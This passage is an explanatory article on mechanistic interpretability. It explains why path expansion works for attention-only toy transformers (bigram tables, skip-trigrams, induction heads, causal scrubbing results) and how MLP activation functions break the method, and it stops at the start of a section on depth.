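# Why the methods that explained attention-only toy transformers do not carry over to full language models

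## The toy models and the five conditions that made them tractable

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computation a trained neural network performs from its weights and internal values. Today they mainly study transformers, the type of network behind almost all language models. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers gave nearly complete accounts of a few very small transformers. The best known had no MLP layers, which all ordinary language models contain. No one has given a comparable account of a language model in commercial use. The reasons are hard to separate because a commercial model differs from the toy ones in size, components, training data and range of tasks all at once.

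### From text to logits

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text "After Ana and Luis sat down, Luis passed the salt to", the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a good model puts much of that probability on "Ana".

The model first looks up each token's embedding, a fixed list of d numbers, where d is the width of the model. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds its output to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the Anthropic paper from which most later work on small transformers takes its vocabulary, treats the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing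 of its own, and what one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them subtracts it.

A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. An attention layer moves information between positions, using several attention heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head scores that position and every earlier one, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current one. One matrix, the QK circuit, determines how much weight each position gets, and another, the OV circuit, determines what information the head adds from it. In the example, a head at the final "to" might put most of its weight on "Ana" and copy that name to the current position.

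An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It computes

MLP(x) = W₂ f(W₁x)

where x is the vector at that position, W₁ maps it up to a wider hidden vector, f is the activation function, and W₂ maps the result back down. Each entry of the hidden vector, after f, is a neuron. The activation function is a simple nonlinear rule that acts on every neuron separately. ReLU, for instance, replaces negative numbers with zero, and GELU is a smoothed relative of it. Without f the two matrices would collapse into one, and the layer would be an ordinary linear map.

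After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the last position into logits, one raw score per vocabulary token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Most models also rescale the residual stream each time a layer reads from it, a step called layer normalization.

### What it means to reverse-engineer a network

Reverse engineering a language model means working out the procedure it uses to produce its outputs. Elhage and colleagues compare this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Running the model, or training a second network to imitate it, can predict the outputs but doesn't reveal the procedure. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they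 interact, and test the hypotheses. The paper defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanism to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to do something practical with it, such as control it.

Choosing the parts is already difficult. Researchers would like the parts to correspond to features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents and uses, whether or not a single neuron stands for it. In the sentence about Ana and Luis, "this name has occurred before" would be a feature. Neurons and heads are the obvious candidates, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with heads.

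The testing step usually relies on ablation, which means removing or replacing a component to see how the output changes. The choice of replacement can affect the results. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, completes sentences of the Ana and Luis type, a task they call indirect object identification. Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers depend on the head's average output. So they replaced the output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name the head is passing on, which varies between sentences, but keeps the constant signal that it is passing on a name. Ablating everything outside a proposed explanation measures its faithfulness, or how closely the components it includes reproduce the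 full model's behaviour on their own.

### Why the first study left out MLP layers

The attention-only models in the 2021 paper had zero, one or two layers, typically with 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, for a width of 768. Elhage and colleagues gave two reasons for leaving out MLP layers. Earlier work of this kind had studied image-recognition networks, which have neurons but nothing like attention heads, so studying the heads alone allowed a cleaner treatment of what was new. The team had also had "much less success" with MLP layers. They called the omission a major weakness.

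Leaving out the MLP layers usually means leaving out two thirds of the weights in each transformer layer. Attention uses four matrices, for queries, keys, values and output. Taken over all heads, each is d by d, where d is the model's width, so attention has 4d² weights per layer. The hidden vector of an MLP layer is usually 4d wide, so W₁ and W₂ have 4d² weights each, which gives the MLP 8d² of the 12d² total. At a width of 768, that is about 2.4 million weights per layer for attention and 4.7 million for the MLP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, itemise the same count, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, used it to point out that a large literature had studied attention, which has the smaller share.

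The count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a large share of the parameters in small models. GPT-2 small has about 39 million embedding weights and 57 million MLP weights, and counting the embeddings lowers the MLP share to a little under half. In large models, including the embedding table barely changes the MLP share.

An attention-only analysis probably misses more than two thirds of an ordinary transformer. Elhage and colleagues observe that many of its attention heads interact with MLP layers, so a researcher who ignores those layers cannot fully explain those heads either.

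### Five conditions

Leaving out the MLP layers was one of several things that made small models tractable. Five conditions recur across the successes:

1. The model has no MLP layers. What remains is close to linear, and a researcher can multiply the weights together into tables that relate tokens directly to tokens (the method known as path expansion).
2. The model, or the part of its behaviour under study, does one narrow task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the attractions of indirect object identification in these terms: the right answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy, and the sentences vary along controlled dimensions.
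3. The inputs are few enough to list, so that an explanation can face every case instead of a sample.
4. Someone knows the target algorithm in advance, and the work becomes a search for a known thing.
5. There is little pressure toward superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

Two results bear on these conditions besides the text-trained models of 2021 and indirect object identification. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained one-layer, one-head models on Max-of-K, the task of returning the largest of K numbers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which here means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after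 division by 113.

| Case | No MLP layers | Narrow task | Inputs listable | Algorithm known in advance | Little pressure toward superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-trained attention-only models, Elhage and colleagues | Yes | No, general web text | No | No | Doubtful: about 50,000 tokens in 768 dimensions |
| Max-of-K, Gross and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, about 16.8 million | Answers known, method easy to guess | Partly: 64 tokens in 32 dimensions |
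| Modular addition, Nanda and colleagues | No, 512 neurons | Yes | Yes, 12,769 | Answers known, method not | Yes: five frequencies do the work |
| Indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues | No, present but unexplained | Yes | No, sampled from 15 templates | Yes | No, a general language model |

The last column is a judgement based on the dimensions and the training task, since none of the four studies measured superposition directly. The column on algorithms does not separate knowing what a network should output from knowing how it computes that output, which is much more helpful. For modular addition, anyone can write down the right answers, but the network computes them using trigonometric identities, a method that researchers "only understood in retrospect", in the words of Sharkey and colleagues. The absence of layer normalization could almost count as a sixth condition. Gross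 and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues trained their models without it, and Elhage and colleagues left it out of their equations, reasoning that most of it can be folded into neighbouring weights.

No two rows agree, so the cases can help separate the causes. The modular addition network had a ReLU on each of its 512 neurons, and Nanda and colleagues still recovered its algorithm, so an activation function alone cannot be what defeats the analysis. Nor can breadth alone, because the text-trained models had to predict any web text, nobody could have listed their inputs, and their weights could still be separated into parts with a clear meaning. How far that counts as understanding is debatable. One head's expanded table has about 2.5 billion entries, and Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression. The procedure is no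 longer mysterious, but it contains far too much for anyone to keep in mind.

The 2021 paper also contains something close to a controlled comparison. In ordinary language models, which have MLP layers and are trained on broad text, it explains some circuits made of attention heads but little of what the MLP layers do. Neither an MLP layer nor broad text blocked the analysis on its own, but the two together did. The usual explanation is superposition, since broad text presumably supplies far more features than a layer has neurons.

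Four cases are too few to settle a question with five variables, however, and "success" meant something different in each. For Max-of-K, it meant a proven lower bound on accuracy. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues replaced most of the neurons with formulas without losing accuracy. For indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that recover 87% of the model's preference for the right name, but they left the MLP layers running and did not explain them. Researchers also tend to publish the attempts that work, so the table includes no failed attempts.

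### A production model for comparison

Current production models meet none of the five conditions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a convenient example because its developer, DeepSeek, has published its dimensions. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 61 layers, a width of 7,168, a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, long documents and text in many languages. The 2021 toy models also trained on broad text, but the web-text collection they drew on held about 23 billion tokens by Kaplan and colleagues' count, roughly 1/1,400 as many.

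Its MLP layers are also further from the textbook form. They use a gated activation function, SwiGLU, in which a neuron's value is the product of two linear functions of the residual stream, one of which is first passed through a nonlinear function. Each layer divides its neurons among 385 blocks, or experts, with 3,072 neurons apiece. One expert runs on every token, and a routing rule selects six more for each token. The model has about 72 million neurons in total, compared with 512 in the modular addition network. Each expert has three weight matrices of 7,168 by 3,072, so the experts together hold roughly 97% of the model's parameters, compared with two-thirds in the older design.

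The model has too many possible inputs to list. There are about 16 billion two-token inputs alone, a thousand times the entire input set for Max-of-K, and the model accepts up to a million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a newer related model, from September 2026, that takes images as well as text.

In the 2021 models, the residual stream was a plain running sum, so a researcher could multiply matrices to get one fixed set of weights between any two layers, however far apart. DeepSeek-V4 instead carries four parallel vectors at each position and mixes them between layers, with weights it computes partly from the input. The weights between two layers therefore change with the text.

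## How path expansion reads an attention-only model

Path expansion multiplies out a transformer the way school algebra multiplies out brackets. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so it acts like a bracket of the form (1 + something), where the 1 stands for the stream passing through unchanged. The whole model is a product of these brackets, and multiplying them out gives a sum in which each term corresponds to one route from the input tokens to the logits. Elhage and colleagues start with a model that has no layers and add one layer at a time.

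### Zero layers: which token follows which

A model with no layers looks up the embedding of the current token and converts it straight into logits. Write the token as t, a list of about 50,000 zeros with a single one at the token's place in the vocabulary. The embedding matrix W_E turns t into d numbers, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns those into about 50,000 logits:

logits = W_U W_E t

The product W_U W_E is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The column for "Barack" holds the logit for each possible next token. Because the model uses only the current token, the best it can do is fit this table to bigram statistics, which measure how often each token follows another. The fit is imperfect because those statistics contain more independent patterns than 768 dimensions can represent.

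The same product appears in every larger transformer, as the path that bypasses all the layers. There it tends to predict the bigrams that the rest of the model doesn't. A typical example is "Obama" after "Barack", which no general rule of grammar would suggest.

### One layer: two tables per head

At each position, an attention head multiplies the vector at every visible position by a value matrix W_V, takes a weighted average of the results, and multiplies that average by an output matrix W_O. The averaging works across positions and the matrices work within each vector, so averaging before or after multiplying gives the same result, and the two matrices can be combined into one, W_OV = W_O W_V. Heads in the same layer run independently and add their outputs together.

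The one-layer model is therefore W_U × (1 + the sum of the heads) × W_E. Multiplying out gives, for the logits at position i:

logitsᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (W_U W_OVʰ W_E) tⱼ

The first term is the bigram table again. The second contains one term per head h. Aʰᵢⱼ is the weight that head h at position i gives to position j, and the matrix in brackets is the head's expanded OV circuit. That circuit is another table from tokens to tokens, listing how much attending to a given token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token.

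The attention weights come from a second table. Before the softmax, the score between positions i and j is

scoreᵢⱼ = tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QKʰ W_E) tⱼ

where W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. This expanded QK circuit gives, for every pair of tokens, how strongly the head at the first token favours the second. The 2021 models add information about position only when they compute queries and keys, so position can affect where a head looks but not what it writes. A few heads depend on little else. One of them attends to the present or the previous token, more or less regardless of what the tokens are.

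If we set aside layer normalization, the softmax is the only nonlinear step in this model. To deal with it, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model on a text, recording every attention weight, and then running it again on the same text with those weights fixed. In the second run, the attention weights are constants and everything else is addition and multiplication by fixed matrices, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens, with each earlier token adding its own contribution.

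A different text produces different attention patterns and so a different linear function. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) derived the same sum over paths nine months before Elhage and colleagues, for another purpose. In its theorem, each path has a product of attention patterns, which depends on the input, and a product of weight matrices, which does not. A researcher can therefore compute the product of weight matrices once and examine it without running the model.

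### Reading the tables

Together, a head's two tables describe three-token patterns that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. Each consists of an earlier source token, the current token, and a possible next token whose logit the head changes. For example, when "Israel" appeared earlier and the current token is "K", one head raises the logit of "nes", which continues the spelling of "Knesset", Israel's parliament.

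The tables mostly show copying. By the team's summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copy, meaning that they raise the logit of whatever token they attend to. The measure relies on the eigenvalues of a matrix. A positive eigenvalue means that the matrix maps some combination of tokens to a positive multiple of itself. Elhage and colleagues treat the measure as strong evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens that the head attends to. Some of the copying involves words that the tokenizer splits differently depending on whether a space comes first. " Ralph" with the space is a single token, but "Ralph" without it becomes "R" and "alph", so a head at "R" attends to an earlier " Ralph" and raises the logit of "alph".

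Each path is readable because it starts at a token and ends at a logit for a token, and both have a known meaning. The vectors in between are much harder to read. No dimension of the residual stream has a fixed role, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the outputs unchanged. The stream is also crowded, with about 50,000 token embeddings and everything the heads write sharing 768 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues give this crowding as a major reason for working with products of weights instead of studying the stream directly.

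Path expansion multiplies together the matrices along each path from tokens to logits, without separating the directions that overlap in the residual stream. If two embeddings overlap, the overlap appears in the final table as a number that changes some logit, and nobody has to decide what the shared direction represents. The method depends on an unbroken chain of matrices, which the activation function of an MLP layer would interrupt.

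### Why "keep in mind" also raises "keep in bay"

The expanded tables can expose mistakes that would look arbitrary from the model's outputs alone. Suppose a head has learned two phrases, "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay", with "keep" as the source token. The QK circuit sets how much the head attends to "keep" when the current token is "in" or "at", and the OV circuit sets how attending to "keep" changes the scores of "mind" and "bay" as the next token. The OV circuit does not depend on the current token, so the head's effect is always a product of two numbers, one for the pair (keep, current token) and one for the pair (keep, next token). A head that raises the scores of both correct phrases therefore also raises those of "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind".

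Suppose, for example, that the attention from "in" to "keep" is 0.5 and the attention from "at" to "keep" is 0.4. Suppose also that attending fully to "keep" adds 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to the logit of "bay".

| Current token | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| at | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 |

Ideally, the head would add nothing for "in bay" and "at mind". It can't do this while still raising both correct phrases, because a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, and each factor is also used in a correct phrase, which would then get nothing too. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the expanded weights and call them bugs, though they think the tradeoff is probably good for the model overall.

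Other terms can hide the error. The bigram table could make "bay" less likely after "in", or the model could use a separate head for each phrase. *An OV-coherent toy model of attention head superposition* recounts how Anthropic researchers later made use of this limit. They trained a toy model on skip-trigrams in which several current tokens attend to the same source, to force it to spread the task over several heads. In such a model, a single head's tables are arithmetically correct but no longer describe a complete unit of behaviour.

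### Two layers: heads that read other heads

With a second attention layer, the model becomes W_U × (1 + layer-two heads) × (1 + layer-one heads) × W_E. Multiplying this out gives the direct path, a term for each head, and a new kind of term for each pair of a layer-one head and a layer-two head.

The new terms come from V-composition, in which the later head moves information that the earlier head has already moved. The two heads' attention patterns multiply into one pattern, and their OV matrices multiply into one OV matrix. The pair therefore acts like one additional head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. For example, a head that finds the subject of a sentence and another that finds the previous clause could combine to find the subject of the previous clause.

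A first-layer head can also change which positions a second-layer head attends to. In Q-composition, the first-layer head's output feeds into the second-layer head's query, the vector that is compared with a key vector at each earlier position. In K-composition, it feeds into those keys. With 12 heads per layer, the residual stream entering layer two is a sum of 13 parts (the embedding and 12 head outputs). The query and key are each computed from such a sum, and the attention score multiplies them, so each second-layer head's score is a sum of 13 × 13 = 169 terms: one involving no first-layer head, 12 for Q-composition alone, 12 for K-composition alone, and 144 for both.

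This expansion is exact only for the scores, before the softmax. The softmax of a sum is not the sum of the softmaxes, so, as Taylor (2024) points out in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, Q- and K-composition cannot strictly appear as separate additive terms in the final output. Freezing the attention pattern avoids this problem only for V-composition.

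### The induction head

In the small two-layer models, composition mostly served one purpose. Elhage and colleagues found second-layer heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. They named these induction heads. Suppose a text has mentioned "Ana Soto", each name being one token, and has now reached "Ana" again:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "Soto" attends one position back and records there that the preceding token was "Ana".
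2. In the second layer, the induction head at the new "Ana" forms its query from its own token, "Ana".
3. Its key at "Soto" comes from the previous-token head's output, which also stands for "Ana". Query and key match, and the head attends to "Soto".
4. The head's OV circuit copies "Soto", raising its logit.

The third step is K-composition. A one-layer model cannot do it, because its key at "Soto" can depend only on that token and its position. One-layer heads can only copy a token to places where it plausibly fits. An induction head uses what followed the current token earlier in the same text, so it can continue a name that never appeared in training.

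Elhage and colleagues tested this account in two ways. First, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that ordinary language statistics couldn't help it. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the previous occurrence of the current token. Second, they checked the weights. If the K-composition term matches equal tokens and the OV circuit copies them, both matrices should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and they did for every induction head. Taylor later built the mechanism by hand, using a fixed previous-token pattern and an identity matrix for matching. It produced the attention pattern characteristic of induction heads on a repeated sequence of six random vectors.

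The team also needed to know whether it could ignore the virtual heads. Each pair might be negligible while all 144 together were not. A virtual head exists only in the expanded equations, so there is no component to switch off, but the following procedure removes these terms by order, meaning the number of heads a path passes through:

1. Run the model normally and save all attention patterns.
2. Run it again with those patterns forced. Save each head's output, but add zero to the residual stream in its place. Only the direct path reaches the logits, and the resulting loss, or prediction error, measures what the bigram table achieves alone.
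3. Run it a third time, adding the outputs saved in the second run. Those outputs came from heads that read nothing but embeddings, so the loss now includes paths through one head and none through two.
4. Repeat, each time adding the outputs saved in the previous run. Each repetition allows paths one head longer.

The drop in loss from one run to the next measures how much paths of that order contribute. In the two-layer model, paths through two heads contributed little, and among paths through one head, those through second-layer heads mattered most. Because the attention patterns stay fixed, the test covers only V-composition. Induction heads depend on K-composition, which is already built into the saved patterns.

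### How many paths there are

With attention frozen, a path either bypasses each layer or goes through one of its H heads. This gives 1 + H choices per layer and (1 + H)^L paths through L layers. Two layers of 12 heads have 13² = 169 paths: one direct path, 24 through a single head, and 144 through two. A model with the dimensions of GPT-3, which has 96 layers of 96 heads, would have 97^96 paths, or about 5 × 10^190, even without its MLP layers.

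Nobody could read that many tables, so the method is useful for deep models only if a small share of the paths accounts for most of the model's output. Taylor gives one reason to expect this. Each head reads from and writes to a small part of the residual stream, so most pairs of heads could in principle have no effect on each other. But the dimensions of the heads in one layer typically add up to the dimension of the whole stream, so some overlap between layers is unavoidable.

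Dong and colleagues offer another reason. They prove that, if the weights are not too large, an attention network without the bypass around each layer loses information extremely fast with depth, until every position holds nearly the same vector. The theorem doesn't cover networks with the bypass, but they infer from it that those networks rely mainly on short paths.

Even if they are right, the 96-layer example still has about 42 million paths that pass through two heads or fewer, each with its own token-to-token table. This count also omits Q- and K-composition, which determine the frozen patterns. In the two-layer model, ablating terms by order showed which ones to examine. Elhage and colleagues expect virtual heads to matter more in larger models, where that shortcut might not be available.

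### What the tables leave unexplained

Even a one-layer model with 12 heads expands into 25 tables, two per head and one for bigrams. They contain more than 60 billion numbers, expanded from about 80 million weights. This size explains the comparison with a giant linear regression.

Individual entries are also easy to misread. An entry may be zero for one head only because another head already produces that effect. QK scores are not comparable across different current tokens, because adding the same amount to every score for a given one leaves the attention weights unchanged.

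A more basic objection to skip-trigrams is that a token's effect depends on which other tokens are present. Attention weights at a position sum to one, so attending more to one token means attending less to the others. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but it deserves more emphasis than they give it.

Skip-trigrams cannot correctly predict the last word of all four sentences in this tiny language: "very good so stay", "not good so leave", "very bad so leave" and "not bad so stay". At "so", they can only add a contribution from the first word to one from the second. The total is the evidence for "stay" over "leave", so it must be positive for "very good" and "not bad", and negative for "not good" and "very bad". But each pair of phrases uses all four words once, so the two positive totals would have to add up to the same amount as the two negative ones, which is impossible.

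A one-layer model with two heads can predict "stay" after "very good" or "not bad", and "leave" after "very bad" or "not good". The first head attends overwhelmingly to "not" if it is present, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the adjective, raising "stay" for "good" and "leave" for "bad". The second head writes nothing if "very" is present, and otherwise raises "leave" for "good" and "stay" for "bad". Read alone, the second head's OV table would suggest that "good" makes "leave" more likely. Understanding what an entry does therefore requires knowing which tokens tend to appear together, which the weights do not record.

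Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained one-layer models on a symbolic version of the task. Each of the 60 possible inputs contains two different names from a set of six, followed by one of them again, and the answer is the name that appears once. A model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. A model with two heads was always right. One of its heads mostly added both names together, while the other mostly contributed the difference between the correct name and the incorrect one.

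Adhikari presents the task as beyond skip-trigrams, which is true only if they ignore position. If they can use position, a model can solve the task by addition, raising the scores of the names in the first two places and lowering the score of the name in the third. The result shows how compact a one-layer solution can be, but the four-sentence language is the stronger counterexample.

The two-layer analysis also needed a correction. To find which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the matrices of each pair and compared the size of the product with what random matrices would give. Their original diagram showed significant K-composition with only one first-layer head, the previous-token head. In a later note, they traced this to a bug that reordered the matrices before measuring the product, which is valid for eigenvalues but not for this measure of size. The faulty version happened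 to respond strongly to the induction pattern and filter out most other composition. The corrected diagram keeps the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Testing the induction story by causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, separately measured how much the simple account of induction misses. Its method, introduced in *Causal Scrubbing*, treats an explanation as a list of the activations that should not matter. Researchers replace those activations with values from a different, randomly chosen text. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

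*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies this to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Two of the heads are induction heads. The paper measures loss only on predictions that follow tokens for which induction tends to beat bigram statistics. The model's loss on these predictions was 0.160, and feeding the two induction heads an unrelated text raised it to 0.213. An explanation's score is the share of this 0.053 gap that the model recovers when the heads receive only the information that is relevant according to the explanation.

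The first explanation was the standard four-step account. The induction heads' values and queries come from token embeddings alone, and their keys from the previous-token head alone. In terms of the expansion, it keeps one of the 9 × 9 = 81 terms in each head's attention score. It recovered 35% of the gap. The team then revised it repeatedly:

| What the induction heads may use | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
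|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads, but only through their typical attention to the current or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The same, with the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The same, with four first-layer heads left intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| As in the third row, with three of those heads treated as always attending to the current token for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
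| The same, with a rule for when the previous-token head deviates | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

Queries were the weakest part of the standard account. Three first-layer heads tend to attend to copies of the current token, and the induction heads use their output. The previous-token head did not always attend to the previous token. For example, when the apostrophe in "I've" took up two tokens, the head at "ve" attended to "I". The 91% explanation leaves the normal behavior of four heads unrestricted, so it explains less of the mechanism than the 89% explanation, which specifies most of that behavior.

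The standard account identifies a real mechanism, and the previous-token head was important throughout. But this model had no MLP layers, the team scored only tokens well suited to induction, and the explanation that recovered 89% was considerably longer than four steps. The same explanations recovered less when scored on all tokens.

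## What an activation function does to the expansion

Adding an MLP layer to the one-layer model breaks path expansion at a single step, the activation function. The algebra still works before and after that step.

### What still expands

A neuron's input is a linear function of the residual stream, which in this model is the token embedding plus the outputs of the heads. Setting layer normalization and biases aside, Elhage and colleagues therefore get nearly the same formula for the neurons' inputs as for the logits of an attention-only model:

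preᵢ = W₁ W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (W₁ W_OVʰ W_E) tⱼ

The only change is that W₁, the matrix leading into the MLP layer, replaces the unembedding W_U. Each row of W₁ W_E belongs to one neuron and lists how much each possible current token raises or lowers that neuron's input. The matrix in brackets does the same for tokens that head h attends to. With 12 heads, 13 paths lead to each neuron, one direct and one through each head.

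The output side is just as simple, since the product W_U W₂ gives the effect of each neuron's value on each logit. This holds for the last MLP layer of any transformer, however deep, because the only nonlinear step after it is normalization.

The activation function f is between the two sides. Separate paths would stay separate through to the logits only if f(a + b) equaled f(a) + f(b), which is not true of ReLU, GELU or SwiGLU.

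### Two paths into one neuron

A ReLU neuron with a bias of −1 outputs only the amount by which its total input exceeds 1. In the text "very good so", one head might contribute 0.8 to that input at "so" because of "very", and another 0.8 because of "good".

| Paths present | Total after the bias | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|
| "very" only | −0.2 | 0 |
| "good" only | −0.2 | 0 |
| both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

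Each path contributes nothing when measured alone, but removing either one eliminates the whole 0.6, so the contributions measured by removal add up to 1.2. Splitting the output evenly would make the contributions add up to 0.6, but it would hide that each path has no effect without the other. The bias simplifies the example, but contributions can fail to add up without one. For instance, inputs of 0.8 and −0.5 then give 0.3 together, but 0.8 and 0 separately.

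This failure to add up makes the neuron useful. Two such neurons, one for "very good" and one for "not bad", can handle the four-sentence language that skip-trigrams could not. Each neuron makes "stay" more likely after its phrase, and a constant preference for "leave" covers the other two sentences.

Cirrincione (2026) argues in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* that a transformer needs its MLP layers to generate nonlinear features. The paper also makes a stronger claim, that MLP layers produce directions outside the span of the token embeddings and that no stack of attention layers could do this. That claim is hard to reconcile with the paper's own theorem that attention with a residual connection usually enlarges the span too.

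Gated neurons have the same problem in another form. A SwiGLU neuron computes Swish(g) × u, where g and u are its two linear functions of the residual stream and Swish(g) is g multiplied by a smooth switch that rises from 0 to 1. Even without the switch, the product of g and u mixes paths. For two paths A and B:

(g_A + g_B)(u_A + u_B) = g_A u_A + g_B u_B + g_A u_B + g_B u_A

Each of the last two terms depends on both paths. If A contributes 0.8 to g and nothing to u, while B contributes 0.8 to u and nothing to g, the product is 0.64, though either path alone would give 0. With 13 paths there are 169 products, and 156 of them involve two different paths. A bilinear layer leaves out the switch, so its output is the sum of these products. With the switch, the output in the example falls to 0.44 and is no longer proportional to g for a fixed u.

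### Replacing the activation function with a polynomial

One option is to approximate the activation function with a polynomial, because powers of a sum can be expanded. The result is a sum of products of paths. With 13 paths, the square of a neuron's input has 169 products and the cube has 2,197 (or 455, if the order of the factors is ignored). A layer of 3,072 neurons, the number in GPT-2 small, has about 6.7 million cubic products. Each relates three input tokens to one neuron, so its full table would have 50,000³ entries.

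*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) approximates the layer with a polynomial in its input coordinates instead of listing paths. The paper derives formulas for the best-fitting polynomial, for both ordinary and gated layers, assuming the inputs follow a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions. A polynomial of degree n needs d × kⁿ coefficients for a layer with k inputs and d neurons, and Belrose and Rigg regard degree 2 as the practical limit. At GPT-2 small's dimensions, degree 2 takes 1.8 billion coefficients per layer, compared with 4.7 million weights in the layer itself, and degree 3 would take 1.4 trillion.

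Quadratic fits explained over 95% of the variance in one network's outputs, but that network had only one hidden layer and classified handwritten digits. Even for this network, the exact quadratic solution for realistic inputs was too large to compute, so the researchers finished the fit by gradient descent.

Results for language models have been less encouraging. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, found the best linear fit for every MLP layer in three small models, then added a compact quadratic term built from 16 products. The added term raised explained variance by a median of less than one percentage point and by at most 13 points. A full quadratic might do better, but the number of coefficients would again be a problem.

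*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu et al., 2024) presents a related method that expands the network around one path at a time. It applies a truncated Taylor series to each nonlinear block, which turns a network of L blocks into 2^L input-to-output paths and a remainder. This recovers nothing from the ReLU neuron above, because the neuron's output and slope are both zero around either path alone, so the entire 0.6 stays in the remainder. A GELU neuron with the same inputs and bias outputs 0.44, of which a first-order expansion recovers 0.19.

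Chen and colleagues report that some of their expansions closely match the logits of several GPT models. But they note that the remainder need not shrink as the polynomials get longer, and they present the method as a way to rewrite a network rather than approximate it.

### Freezing the neurons

The other way out copies the trick that worked for attention. On any given input, each ReLU neuron is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off. Record which neurons are on, hold that pattern fixed, and the layer becomes

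MLP(x) = W₂ D W₁ x

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. (Biases add a constant.) Everything is a matrix again, the paths separate, and the result is exact.

In the example, the neuron is on, so "very" gets 0.8, "good" gets 0.8 and the bias gets −1, which sum to 0.6. But this split depends on the neuron being on, and it is on only because both paths contribute. Without "very", the frozen map predicts −0.2, while the real neuron outputs 0.

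The map is therefore reliable only for inputs that leave the pattern unchanged. A layer of n neurons has up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 10^925 for 3,072 neurons. Inputs with 768 dimensions can't produce most of these, but the limit is still above 10^700, so nobody can examine the linear maps one by one.

Smooth activation functions have no on-off pattern, but a similar method works. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) froze the Swish factor of each gated neuron, the attention weights and the normalization divisors at their values for one text. This left a linear map from the token embeddings to the model's output vector. In Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, the map reproduced that vector with a relative error of about one in a million at standard numerical precision. Golden applied the method to models of up to 70 billion parameters. For the prompt "The bridge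 out of Marin is the", the main directions of the map corresponded to words such as "bridge" and "highway", although those for early layers were unintelligible.

Any product g × u is exactly linear in u once g is fixed, so the tiny error mainly confirms that the code is correct and is little evidence of how simple these models are. The choice of what to freeze is also partly arbitrary. In the gated example, path A supplied g and path B supplied u. Freezing the Swish factor attributes the whole output to B, while freezing u and the switch attributes it all to A, and both maps are exact. Golden also found that the map changes drastically a short distance from the original input, so each text needs its own map.

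Weaker forms of local linearity may extend further. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) fitted small linear models to how a disturbance travels through the layers of GPT-2 on a single prompt, with the context held fixed. The fit improved from the smallest GPT-2 to the large version. Each fit helps predict the effect of nudging the model, but only around the prompt it was fitted on.

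### Depth multiplies both costs

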